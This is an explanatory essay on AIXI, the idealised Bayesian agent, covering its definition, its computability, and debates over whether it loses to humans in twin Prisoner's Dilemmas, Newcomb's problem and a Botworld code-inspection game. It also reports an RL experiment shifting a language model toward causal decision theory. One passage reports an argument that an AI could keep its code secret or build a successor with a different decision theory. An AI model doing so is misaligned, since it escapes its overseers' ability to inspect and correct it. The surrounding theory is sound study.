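# Whether AIXI-like agents fail where humans do not, and what their failures show about Bayesian decision theory

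## What AIXI is and what counts as failing

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-making agent, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent receives observations and rewards from an unknown world. It considers every computable hypothesis about how that world works, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it requires unlimited computation, but it is useful as a limit case. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats it as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence.

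Since 2003, critics have described situations in which they claim AIXI or a similar agent fails and an ordinary person would not. In some, the agent plays a simple game; in others, it can seize control of its reward signal or damage the computer it runs on. Defenders answer that people share the weakness, avoid it only through inborn knowledge, or were never in the same situation. The dispute matters beyond AIXI because AIXI applies the standard Bayesian account of rational choice with no limit on thinking time. A failure that people avoid would therefore suggest either that the account lacks something or that the comparison is unfair. Deciding between these explanations requires an exact definition of AIXI and a clear sense of what counts as failing.

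### The Bayesian framework and the Solomonoff prior

In the Bayesian framework, a rational agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis it considers. When evidence comes in, the agent conditions on it by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the evidence, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The agent chooses actions by maximising expected utility. For each available action, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the largest sum. Whether this is the right tool for describing real agents is disputed. AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which utility is a number, called the reward, that the agent receives with each observation.

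Conditioning multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there no matter what the agent sees. The hypotheses that start above zero make up the agent's hypothesis class, which determines what the agent can learn. A learning problem is realisable if the true environment is in that class. Most of the favourable results about Bayesian learning hold only for realisable problems.

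The framework doesn't specify where the starting probabilities come from. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, proposed deriving them from computer programs. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. A universal Turing machine (UTM) can imitate any other. Given a description of a machine followed by that machine's input, it writes what that machine would have written. Once one UTM is chosen as the reference, every computable process can be expressed as a program for it, a string of bits with a definite length.

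Now feed the reference machine coin flips. The chance that the flips happen to spell out one particular program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$, and this is the weight of that program in the Solomonoff prior. A program ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. The probability that the machine's output begins with a string $x$ is the sum of the weights of all programs that produce such an output:

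$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the reference machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. The rule quantifies Occam's razor by giving shorter programs more weight, and it gives every program a positive weight.

The sum includes random processes as well as deterministic ones. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, point out that some programs fix their output completely, while others are samplers, which keep reading coin flips and use them for randomness. They prove that for any statistical model that a computer can evaluate and that meets some mild smoothness conditions, there is a single fixed sampler whose output follows the model closely. The probability that $M$ gives to the data therefore never drops below a fixed fraction of the probability that the model gives, however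 long the data run. A person who forecasts with an explicit model of this kind can thus beat Solomonoff's forecasts only by a bounded amount, so if AIXI does worse than people at some task, that task is unlikely to be plain statistical forecasting.

Some programs write a few symbols and then halt or loop forever without writing more. Their weight counts only towards the symbols they wrote, so the probabilities that the next symbol is 0 and that it is 1 may add up to less than one. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure, and the gap represents the chance that the sequence ends.

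The prior depends on which UTM one picks, since a program may be short on one machine and long on another. The two lengths differ by at most the length of an interpreter that translates between the machines. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) treated this dependence as slight, but later work showed that some choices of UTM can stop the agent from learning at all.

### The AIXI formula

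In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the forecaster watches a sequence and cannot affect it. Hutter extended the theory by letting the forecaster act. The agent and its environment take turns. In turn $k$, the agent sends an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_k$. Hutter models both as Turing machines joined by two tapes, one carrying actions and the other percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor write.

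An environment, then, is a program $q$ that takes in actions and puts out percepts. It must respect the order of time: it may read actions up to turn $k$ before producing $e_k$, and no later ones. With $m$ as the last turn, AIXI's action in turn $k$ is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

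For one complete sequence of actions and percepts, from the first turn to the last, the innermost sum adds the weights of all programs that would produce those percepts if fed those actions. The turns before $k$ have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that would have produced different percepts in them. This conditions on the history without a separate step. The remaining weights don't need to be rescaled, because dividing them all by the same number wouldn't change how the actions compare.

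The formula multiplies the weights by the reward still to come in that story, $r_k+\cdots+r_m$. The last turn, $m$, is the agent's horizon, and Hutter regards the choice of $m$ as the only significant arbitrary element in the definition. An agent with no last turn needs a discount, which shrinks distant rewards so that the total stays finite.

The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs represent the agent's planning. The agent maximises over its own actions and averages over the percepts it might receive, which the environment determines. It does so in the order the actions and percepts will occur, because a good second action may depend on the first percept. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax, and one could use it to play backgammon given unlimited computing time. The $\arg\max$ selects the first action of the best plan. The agent takes that action, receives a percept, and repeats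 the whole calculation.

In the condition under the innermost sum, the actions are an input to $q$. A program has to account for the percepts, but it needs no extra length for the actions, however intricate they are, and it loses no weight for failing to predict them. AIXI therefore gets evidence about which program is the true one only from the percept that follows an action, not from taking the action.

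This feature makes AIXI a Cartesian agent, one that models the world as separate from itself and linked to it only by actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention the usual comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is computing the player. An embedded agent, such as a person or a physical computer, is part of the world it reasons about and can be changed by it. Many of AIXI's alleged failures start from the mismatch between its Cartesian model and the situation of an embedded agent.

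### Three programs and two levers

As a toy example of the formula, suppose the agent faces two levers and has two turns. The reference machine has only three environment programs, A, B and C, with the codes 0, 10 and 110. Their lengths of one, two and three bits give them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The remaining code, 111, produces no output, so the weights add up to 7/8 instead of one, and the mixture is a semimeasure.

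| Program | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Best possible total | AIXI's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 1/4 | 4 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| C | 1/8 | 4 | 9 on the first pull, then 0 | 13 | 9 |

If the agent starts with the left lever, it gets a reward of 4 under all three programs, so it learns nothing, and its best second move is to pull the left lever again. The total reward is 8 in every case, and the formula gives this plan a score of 8 × 7/8 = 7.

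Pulling the right lever first is risky, but the agent learns from it whether program A is the true one. If the reward is 0, A is true, and the agent can switch to the left lever for 4, which contributes 4 × 1/2 = 2. If the reward is 9, the true program is B or C. Pulling right again brings the total to 18 under B and leaves it at 9 under C, which contributes 18 × 1/4 + 9 × 1/8 = 5.625. This is better than switching to the left, which would bring the total to 13 under either program and contribute 13 × 3/8 = 4.875. The whole plan scores 2 + 5.625 = 7.625, more than the 7 for starting on the left, so the agent pulls the right lever.

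An agent that looked only one turn ahead would have gone left, since 4 × 7/8 is slightly more than 9 × 3/8. AIXI explores here because what it learns raises its expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues stress that exploration results from the maximisation itself, without an added bonus for curiosity, and stops once the agent is certain enough.

If the reward is 9, program A is ruled out because it predicted 0. The remaining weights, 1/4 for B and 1/8 for C, rescale to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The right lever now has an expected reward of 2/3 × 9 = 6, while the left lever gives a certain 4, so the agent pulls right again. If B is true, it gets another 9. If C is true, it gets nothing, which is 4 less than it would have got from the left lever.

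So the agent reaches the best possible total in only one of the three worlds. In world A, the most likely one, the simple rule "always pull left" earns twice as much as the agent does. But AIXI's plan earns about 8.7 points on average under the weights it started with, while the simple rule earns 8. No other plan has a higher average than AIXI's, so calling its loss in world A a failure requires knowing more than the agent did.

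### What the theorems cover

The best results concern prediction. Let $\mu$ be the true process, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program for it. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that the expected sum of squared differences between his predictor's probabilities and the true ones, over an infinite sequence of bits, is at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is roughly 350. Since the sum is finite, the individual errors must shrink to zero. The proof assumes only that $\mu$ is computable, which makes the problem realisable.

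For AIXI, this result holds only on-policy, meaning that its forecasts converge to the truth along the sequence of actions it actually takes. An agent that pulls the left lever ten thousand times will predict the left lever almost perfectly but may stay badly wrong about the right one. Hutter recognised that for AIXI's choices to approach those of an agent that knows $\mu$, its forecasts would also have to become accurate for the actions it rejects. He established good behaviour, under a bounded horizon, for environments where accuracy does extend to those actions, and noted that some environments of practical interest lack this property.

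No policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI when computable environments are weighted by AIXI's own prior, the Solomonoff prior. This is true by construction, because AIXI is defined as maximising that average. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed the same average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI ranks first on it by definition. That makes the measure a poor way to settle the argument with critics who deny that an average over all computable worlds is what counts, or who point to particular worlds where a person seems to do better. Hutter also showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He presented this as a minimum requirement for an optimal agent.

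No bound on AIXI's losses can hold in every environment. Hutter's HeavenHell example shows this with two environments. In one, taking action 1 on the first turn leads to a reward of 1 on every turn, and taking action 0 leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. The agent cannot observe which environment it is in before it acts, so any fixed rule for the first move leads to a reward of 0 forever in one of them. The zero-reward branch is a trap, a state that the agent cannot leave and that permanently lowers the reward it can obtain. A second example has no traps. One action out of a huge number gives a reward and all others give nothing, like the code of a safe. Whatever order the agent tries the codes in, the correct one may come last, so the number of errors can grow as $2^{K(\mu)}$. A 20-bit code may take about a million attempts. In pure prediction, the corresponding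 loss grows only in proportion to $K(\mu)$.

Both examples defeat any agent that doesn't know the answer in advance, including a person. Hutter concluded that an agent should not be blamed much for a single wrong decision if it had too little information to get it right. He suggested counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward, so that a step into hell counts as one mistake. He claimed that AIXI's share of wrong decisions tends to zero in every environment "of relevance". He proved neither this claim nor his larger thesis that AIXI is universally optimal, which he presented as something "we expect".

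Hutter reports that if a single policy's average reward approaches the optimum in every environment of a class, then a Bayesian agent whose prior covers just that class achieves this too. Such policies exist for narrower classes such as repeated games and slot-machine problems with unknown odds. HeavenHell shows that no such policy exists for AIXI's own class, so the result does not carry over to it.

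### AIXItl and the cost of being incomputable

Evaluating the formula requires knowing which programs will ever produce the percepts seen so far. Some programs run for a very long time before they write the next symbol, and others never write it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell the two apart. One can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight once that program produces the percepts. The total approaches the true sum from below, but one cannot know how much weight remains to be added. AIXI is therefore incomputable, regardless of the size of the planning problem.

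Hutter's response was AIXItl, a computable variant with limits on program length ($l$) and on computing steps per turn ($t$). It searches for programs that provably don't overestimate their own expected reward, rather than approximating the formula directly. The procedure is roughly as follows.

1. Each candidate program must deliver two things in every turn: an action, and a number that it puts forward as a lower bound on the expected reward from following it.
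2. Before the first turn, AIXItl goes through all proofs up to a chosen length in a formal system of logic. It keeps the candidates for which it finds a proof that the number never exceeds the program's true expected reward under AIXI's prior, and discards the rest.
3. In every turn it runs all the remaining candidates for up to $t$ steps each, finds the one with the highest number, and takes that program's action.

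The proof in the second step stops programs from overstating their value. Without it, a program that put forward an enormous number every turn would always win. The work per turn is of the order of $t\cdot 2^{l}$, and even an $l$ of 100 bits gives about $10^{30}$ candidates. Checking the proofs takes longer still, but happens only once.

The proof requirement also limits Hutter's optimality result for AIXItl. The agent does at least as well as any program that stays within the length and time limits and can justify its actions with a provable bound. A program may act very well but have no such proof, or none short enough to find, and AIXItl will then reject it. People routinely act sensibly without proving anything. Hutter doubted that good decisions are ever completely separate from some process of justifying them above a certain level of complexity, but he conceded that the justification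 might not yield a usable bound.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how far AIXI itself is from computable. The hierarchy ranks problems by difficulty, and each level assumes a machine that can look up the answers to halting questions about the level below. Leike and Hutter focus on the level called limit computability. A quantity is limit computable if some ordinary algorithm keeps revising its answer and comes as close as one likes to the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has got close. They argue that an ideal agent should be limit computable, because otherwise no finite amount of computation approaches it and the ideal is useless as a guide to practice.

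AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit computable under Hutter's original way of computing value. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and it is hard to establish that they are tied, even though either would do. The other is that the original definition of value in effect assumes that the interaction goes on forever. Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles by computing value recursively, turn by turn, and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable but still not computable. They leave a gap between their upper and lower bounds on how hard it is to compute an exactly optimal agent under the recursive definition.

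The Solomonoff prior is less of an obstacle to computability than AIXI's planning. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) places several versions of the prior in the arithmetical hierarchy and shows that the standard version allows limit-computable predictions. The paper also gives a limit-computable agent, adapted from BayesExp, with a guarantee that AIXI lacks: its shortfall from the optimum, averaged over time, converges to zero. The agent achieves this by exploring deliberately, whereas AIXI explores only if doing so raises expected reward.

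AIXI's incomputability matters here mainly because it places AIXI outside its own hypothesis class. That class consists of environments whose probabilities a computer can at least approach from below, and AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than that. No hypothesis in the class therefore describes a world in which an AIXI is running.

This does no harm as long as the agent stands outside the world, because its actions are then free input and the environment can be computable. If the world contains the agent itself or a second AIXI, the problem is not realisable and the convergence theorem no longer applies. AIXItl has a similar gap because it needs about $t\cdot 2^{l}$ steps per turn and so is not among the $t$-step programs it searches. Later versions of AIXI use reflective oracles to include agents like themselves in the class.

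### Comparing AIXI with a person

A healthy adult comes to any test with evolved dispositions and decades of experience, whereas AIXI, in most thought experiments, starts with an empty history. If the adult does better, the cause may be a difference in what they knew at the start rather than in how they reason.

Hutter raised this point about robots in 2003. A robot whose battery is running down works perfectly until it stops, and by then it is too late for it to learn about batteries. He concluded that such a machine cannot start from scratch. He observed that animals do not either, since they have reflexes, innate behaviour and internal rewards tied to the state of their organs, and the young of many species have protectors. Humans rely on a long, protected childhood, and a newborn left to discover dangers by trial and error would fare no better than the robot.

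A fair comparison gives AIXI and the person the same information. Experience is easy to equalize, because AIXI's first percept can include a record $z$ of everything the person has seen. Hutter notes that the prediction bound then shrinks, because it depends on $K(\mu|z)$ instead of $K(\mu)$, where $K(\mu|z)$ is the length of the shortest description of the world for someone who already has $z$.

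Dispositions, such as a child's fear of heights, are harder to give AIXI because they are not entries in a record of observations. A designer could build in something like that fear by choosing a UTM on which "falling hurts" is a short program, or by restricting the hypothesis class, but Genewein and colleagues warn that restricting the class introduces strong assumptions, at least implicitly. Hutter worried that evolution, with its enormous computing power, might have encoded in our genes something that guides human reasoning and that no short algorithm could rediscover in reasonable time. If he was right, the human advantage would be real, but it would be little evidence against Bayesian reasoning.

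Computation, by contrast, favors AIXI, which has no limit on how much it can compute. Given a public key and an encrypted message, it can recover the text from almost no data, because the rule for decryption is short to state, even though it takes very long to run. A person who cannot do this has enough information but too little time to compute the answer. So AIXI has the advantage in any contest decided by thinking time, and cases where a person still does better deserve attention.

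There remains the question of what "AIXI fails" asserts. It can mean four things, which call for different evidence.

The most damaging kind of failure is a shortfall, in which AIXI earns less reward than a person would with the same information. To show a shortfall, a critic has to specify an environment, work out what AIXI does in it, and show that the person's advantage does not come from knowing more. HeavenHell does not show one, because a person at that fork would also be guessing. The example of the robot's battery does not show one either, unless the robot is given what every adult knows about machines that run down.

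AIXI might also hold a false belief that no evidence can correct. This happens when it assigns the true environment probability zero, because conditioning can't raise a probability of zero. This is a defect in the agent's beliefs, but it may not lower its reward, as when the nearest hypothesis in its class leads to the same actions. In a milder case, evidence would correct the belief, but the agent's own policy keeps it from ever seeing that evidence. Examples are the left-lever agent that is wrong about the right lever, and a person who wrongly thinks they dislike olives and has refused to taste them since the age of five.

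Often the objection to AIXI is only that it lacks a performance guarantee. Either nobody has proved that it does well in some class of environments, or someone has proved that no such theorem can hold. AIXI may still perform well in most cases of interest. Humans have no such guarantee either, so it would be odd to hold its absence against AIXI while excusing humans because of their good track record.

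And sometimes the formalism is undefined in the situation described. The formula specifies an action for every history of actions and percepts, on the assumption that this action is what gets written to the output tape. It has no term for an event in the environment that rewrites the agent, because in the formalism the environment cannot alter the agent's work tape. The definition therefore doesn't determine what AIXI does after a power surge has changed its code. A critic who says what AIXI "would do" in that case has added assumptions about how the mathematics maps onto a physical machine, and the verdict depends on those assumptions at least as much as on AIXI.

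## 2003 to 2014: games that a person can win and AIXItl cannot

In 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told a mailing list on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that he had found a class of physically realisable problems that AIXI, as far as he could tell, could not solve even in principle. He wrote that people solve these problems easily and get the maximum reward. Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AGI system called Novamente, replied that he didn't see this and didn't believe it, though he admitted he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI.

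They had been arguing about whether programmers could teach an AI morality through experience, without working out a theory first. Yudkowsky used AIXI as a test case. The designer of an unfinished system can answer any objection by promising another component, but AIXI is completely defined, so nobody can defend it that way.

He was attacking Hutter's claim that AIXItl is superior to every other agent with the same limits on time and program length. A posting in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* described AIXItl as provably matching the intelligence of any program of that length, up to constant factors, but left out Hutter's condition about provable bounds. If human thought is a computation of limited size, this looser claim also covers people, and one fair game that people win and AIXItl loses would refute it.

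### What Yudkowsky counted as fair

Yudkowsky wanted a challenge that was intuitively fair, physically possible and similar to important real-world situations. It had to be solvable by rational reasoning that was unavailable to AIXItl. He measured success only by reward, so harming people along the way would not count against AIXItl.

Shane Legg guessed that the challenge might involve Gödel sentences. Kurt Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic and build a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Legg imagined giving AIXI a series of mathematical statements, some of them Gödel sentences, and rewarding it for each one it correctly judged true or false.

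Yudkowsky rejected the idea because people have no special access to such truths. Gödel's sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system itself can prove that conditional. Mathematicians believe their systems are consistent mostly because nobody has found a contradiction yet, and AIXItl can also learn from experience in this way. After losing reward on a few Gödel sentences, it would look for a more complicated rule that fits its marks, and would eventually find the examiner's rule if that rule is within its limits. Yudkowsky expected people to do worse. Someone who had done well by calling every such sentence true would probably say the same of a sentence built from their own reasoning, and so make it false.

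A quiz cannot meet his conditions, because AIXItl can learn from the marks whatever a person can. He thought the flaw was in how AIXI chooses an action once it has its beliefs. He said that AIXI's decision process couldn't handle "Golden correlations", meaning correlations between an agent's decision and those of similar agents elsewhere. His example was a Prisoner's Dilemma played against a copy. As a reader on the forum LessWrong later summarised it, AIXI would defect even against its mirror image, because it would not recognise the symmetry.

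### One round against an exact copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without communicating. The table gives the row player's reward.

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The usual argument for defecting is that it earns a higher reward whatever the other player does. Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out this argument with slightly different numbers. If the copy cooperates with probability $c$, regardless of what the agent chooses, then cooperating has an expected reward of $3c$ and defecting has an expected reward of $5c+(1-c)=1+4c$. Defecting is better by $1+c$, which is at least 1.

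But if the copy is certain to make the same choice, two of the four cells can never occur. Cooperating then brings 3 and defecting brings 1, so an agent that wants reward should cooperate.

AIXI's formula does not by itself determine which of these calculations AIXI carries out. An environment program may read the agent's action before it produces the next percept, and the copy's move is part of that percept. AIXI's hypothesis class therefore includes a very short program that pays 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, as well as many programs in which the copy's move has nothing to do with the agent's. Let $w$ be the probability that AIXI gives to programs in which the moves match, and let $c$ be the chance of cooperation under the rest. Cooperating is better when

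$$w>\frac{1+c}{3+c}.$$

The right-hand side ranges from 1/3, if the copy would otherwise surely defect, to 1/2, if it would otherwise surely cooperate. An AIXI that assigns matching a probability above 1/2 therefore cooperates, and one that assigns it a probability below 1/3 defects.

For an AIXI that knows some physics, $w$ will probably be well below one in three. Suppose its past percepts include everything an educated person knows about machines and a description of the copy in the next room. A program that models this world takes the agent's action as an input and connects it to the movements of the agent's body. It doesn't need to connect that input to the machine next door, which runs on its own circuits. A program that makes the moves match needs an extra rule that overrides the copy's behaviour, and even a ten-bit rule brings $w$ down to about one in a thousand. AIXI and its copy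 then both defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

This would be a real shortfall in reward, and more knowledge of physics wouldn't remove it. A person who knows that the opponent is an exact duplicate can reason that the duplicate will reach the same conclusion they do. AIXI can't reason this way because it treats its own action as a free input, which its programs don't explain. AIXItl also can't predict its copy by running it, because the copy runs far longer than any of AIXItl's candidate programs is allowed to.

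### Playing the copy many times

If the game continues for many rounds, AIXI can learn from the results. The two machines start out identical, and as long as they make the same move, they receive the same percepts and so make the same move in the next round. Although the real opponent is incomputable, each machine receives exactly the percepts it would get from a short program that sets the opponent's move equal to the machine's own.

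Whether AIXI finds this out depends on whether it ever tries cooperating. If both machines defect every time, the rule "the other player always defects" fits the evidence as well as the matching rule does, and the ratio of their weights never changes. Suppose that only these two hypotheses remain, that matching has probability $w$, and that there are $N$ rounds to go. Defecting throughout brings $N$. Cooperating once brings $3N$ in total if the moves match, since AIXI will continue to cooperate, and $N-1$ if they don't, since it will go back to defecting after a round with no reward. The experiment is worthwhile when

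$$w\cdot 3N+(1-w)(N-1)>N,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad w>\frac{1}{2N+1}.$$

With one round left, this is the earlier threshold of 1/3. With 100 rounds left, a probability of 0.5% is enough, and an AIXI that starts with a probability of 0.1% will try cooperating if about 500 rounds remain.

One success isn't enough to show that the copy always matches AIXI's move, because the copy might have switched for independent reasons. AIXI may then defect in the hope of getting 5, but its copy will defect as well, and AIXI will get 1. Any theory in which the copy follows an independent schedule has to encode each of these switches, so its program gets longer every time. The matching rule takes AIXI's moves as input and doesn't have to encode them. It predicts every percept with certainty, so its weight never falls, and AIXI's total surprise over the game (the sum of the negative base-two logarithms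 of the probabilities it gave to what happened) cannot exceed the rule's length in bits. AIXI ends up cooperating in every round, including the last, where standard game theory recommends defecting.

All of this is within what learning agents of this kind do in practice. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) reports that AIXI, which can only be run in approximate form, learned Kuhn poker (a tiny three-card version of poker) and other games by trial and error. The argument does assume that AIXI's prior does not give heavy weight to any hypothesis under which cooperating leads to disaster, since such a prior could stop the experiment permanently.

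So "even in principle" is too strong for the repeated game. It fits the single round better, where the comparison with people depends on what AIXI's record may contain. Letting AIXI watch a thousand other pairs of identical machines make matching moves would probably help little, because ordinary physics predicts those matches without any link between AIXI's own action and its copy's. AIXI needs a history of its own games with a copy. People can understand the argument the first time they hear it, even though they have no such history either.

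### What people choose

Yudkowsky's claim is about what people do, and a person can see the point of an argument without acting on it. The best-known puzzle with the same structure is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put either a million dollars or nothing in a closed box, next to an open box containing a thousand dollars. A player may take both boxes or only the closed one, and the predictor put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Taking both boxes always adds a thousand dollars to whatever the closed box holds, but players who take only the closed box nearly always leave with more money than those who take both.

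In a 2013 survey of more than a thousand LessWrong users, about nine times as many chose to take one box, the winning choice, as chose to take both. However, the question was hypothetical, and Yudkowsky had argued for one-boxing on the forum for years. The survey shows that people can adopt this way of reasoning, but it is weak evidence that ordinary people use it without prompting.

Cooperation between strangers would not be good evidence either. People cooperate out of sympathy, habit or concern for their reputation, none of which requires thinking about whether the other player reasons the same way. Yudkowsky regards the standard presentation of the dilemma as fake for a related reason: players who care about each other don't really have the preferences in the table. Players' choices can also match often without being correlated. If 90 percent of a population cooperates, two random members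 make the same choice 82 percent of the time even if their choices are independent. In that case, with the payoffs above, a cooperator earns 2.7 on average and a defector earns 4.6. A player has a selfish reason to cooperate only if their own choice is evidence about their partner's, and hardly anyone ever meets such a partner.

Software does meet copies of itself, so language models can be tested in a way that people cannot. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 descriptions of dilemmas in which it faced another instance of itself. In one, two market stalls with the same goods must each decide whether to keep the standard price or cut it. In a sample from the first training step, the model first argued for cutting the price, went back and forth several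 times, and finally kept it, reasoning that the other instance would reach the same conclusion.

Mutual cooperation paid each side 1 and mutual defection paid each 0. If only one side defected, it received 2 and the other received -1. For each description, the researchers sampled 16 answers, graded each by the average points it would earn against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If a share $c$ of the partners cooperates, cooperating earns $2c-1$ and defecting earns $2c$. Defecting always earns 1 point more, so training favours it in any mixed group, even though each member would earn 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

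The training also affected the model's opinions. When asked which decision theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to choose causal decision theory, which recommends defecting against a copy. On a benchmark of 130 questions about such problems, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with a rival theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 switched the other way. The model called cooperation in a twin dilemma irrational in 0 of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

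The experiment used a simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and the researchers expect the pressure to be weaker and noisier in realistic training. The grading compares each answer with a fixed collection of other answers, which amounts to treating the copy's move as independent. This mechanism matters to the dispute about AIXI because it shows that an agent can come to defect against itself without anything like AIXI's prior or its planning, and that training can create or remove a disposition to cooperate.

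### Causal and functional decision theory

People disagree about the single round because they define "the expected utility of an action" differently. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes and holds everything else fixed, including the copy's move and the contents of the closed box. Evidential decision theory uses the probabilities an agent would have after learning that it had taken the action. Functional decision theory selects the best output for the agent's decision procedure, given that the same output appears wherever that procedure runs.

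Yudkowsky already had a version of the functional view in 2003. His Golden Law was first of all the observation that sufficiently similar decision processes give identical or correlated outputs. From this he concluded that an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of the mathematical object that represents its decision process, not just the output of one physical machine. He noted that this doesn't require altruism, because an agent that cares only about its own reward can still benefit from the correlation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer on the same list, doubted that game theorists accepted this kind of reasoning, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had called superrationality.

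Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in a related discussion, put the case against it. As he understood the consensus among game theorists, cooperating in the dilemma and taking one box in Newcomb's problem are irrational actions that happen to lead to a larger payoff. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Status of Superrationality*, answered that game theory had not caught up, and that his rule recommends what any sane person who isn't a game theorist would do, though he gave no figures for the second claim. His stronger argument is that a theory of how to maximize reward is wrong if those who follow it predictably get less.

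AIXI fits causal decision theory only partly in Newcomb's problem, though readers usually class it as causal because it learns nothing from having chosen an action. AIXI sees the contents of the closed box after it acts, so a program in its class can fill the box according to the action. Such a program gets the order of hidden events wrong but predicts the percepts perfectly. After enough rounds AIXI will take one box, just as it learns to cooperate with its copy. If the box were transparent, AIXI would see the contents before acting, and no program in its class could make them depend on a later choice.

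Cole Wyeth, co-author of the 2025 paper on embeddedness failures, defends causal decision theory. A predictor can usually find out what a program will do only by running it. An agent that knows this can't be sure whether it is the real player or the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the real box to be full or empty. If the two cases are equally likely, taking one box gains an expected $500,000 and gives up an expected $500, for a net gain of $499,500. Wyeth suggests, with some hesitation, that a causal agent would therefore behave exactly as functional decision theory recommends.

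The calculation assumes that the simulated player cares about the real player's money. AIXI adds up the rewards on its own input channel, and a simulation that stops after the choice delivers no reward there, so AIXI as Hutter defined it would have no reason to give up the thousand dollars. The reply also doesn't apply to the twin dilemma, where neither copy runs inside the other and each can still treat the other's move as fixed.

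Wyeth also argues that an AI with the causal theory could notice its own weakness, keep its code secret, or build a successor with a better theory. The first two abilities would protect it from blackmail but wouldn't help it cooperate with a copy. His stronger objection is that he knows of no precise formulation of functional decision theory. The theory needs a criterion for when two physical processes count as running the same procedure, and "sufficiently similar" doesn't provide one. AIXI's formula specifies an action for every history, while functional decision theory is clear only when the similarity is obvious. Related work keeps AIXI's framework but changes what the agent predicts. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions. Some self-predicting agents cooperate with copies.

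One LessWrong commenter distrusted the whole method because, for every game that makes a feature of a decision theory look good, there is another in which that feature is useless or harmful. This is true of any single game, but the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of cooperation, so calling it cherry-picked is hard to justify.

### A partner who reads the code

In 2014, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's institute was by then called, described games that AIXItl loses for a different reason. In these games, the other player looks at the machine that runs the agent. Soares set the first game in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots carry small computers, each with a row of memory registers. One register holds the robot's program, and another holds the program's output, which is the robot's next command.

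The game lasts five steps on a grid with two cells. A robot called Rob starts on the left with cargo worth $1. A robot called Omega starts on the right with cargo worth $100 and shields that Rob cannot break. Rob's reward is the total value of what robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega is willing to trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob has visibly bound itself to the exchange. Omega checks this by reading the first eight registers of Rob's computer, without trying to simulate Rob. The registers must contain a particular, very simple program that waits, drops the cargo, waits again, and only then runs code of Rob's choosing.

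Rob wins like this:

1. It moves to the right cell, where Omega can inspect it.
2. It replaces the contents of its first eight registers with the program that Omega wants to see.
3. That program drops the $1 cargo, and Omega drops the $100 cargo.
4. Rob's next program picks up the $100 cargo.
5. Rob returns to the left cell.

Soares wrote a minimal program that does all this. AIXItl can't if it runs on Rob's computer in the obvious way, with its actions going to the output register. The second step requires changing the register that holds AIXItl itself, and no command in the output register does that. Repeating the game with Rob's memory preserved doesn't help, because AIXItl may learn exactly what Omega wants and still be unable to provide it, though it can stay at home and keep its dollar.

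Soares argued only against the idea that AIXItl is superior to every other agent of its size once it is a physical part of the world. There, AIXItl affects the world through its own code as well as its output channel, and it has no way of choosing that code. An AIXItl outside Botworld could win easily if it chose Rob's program.

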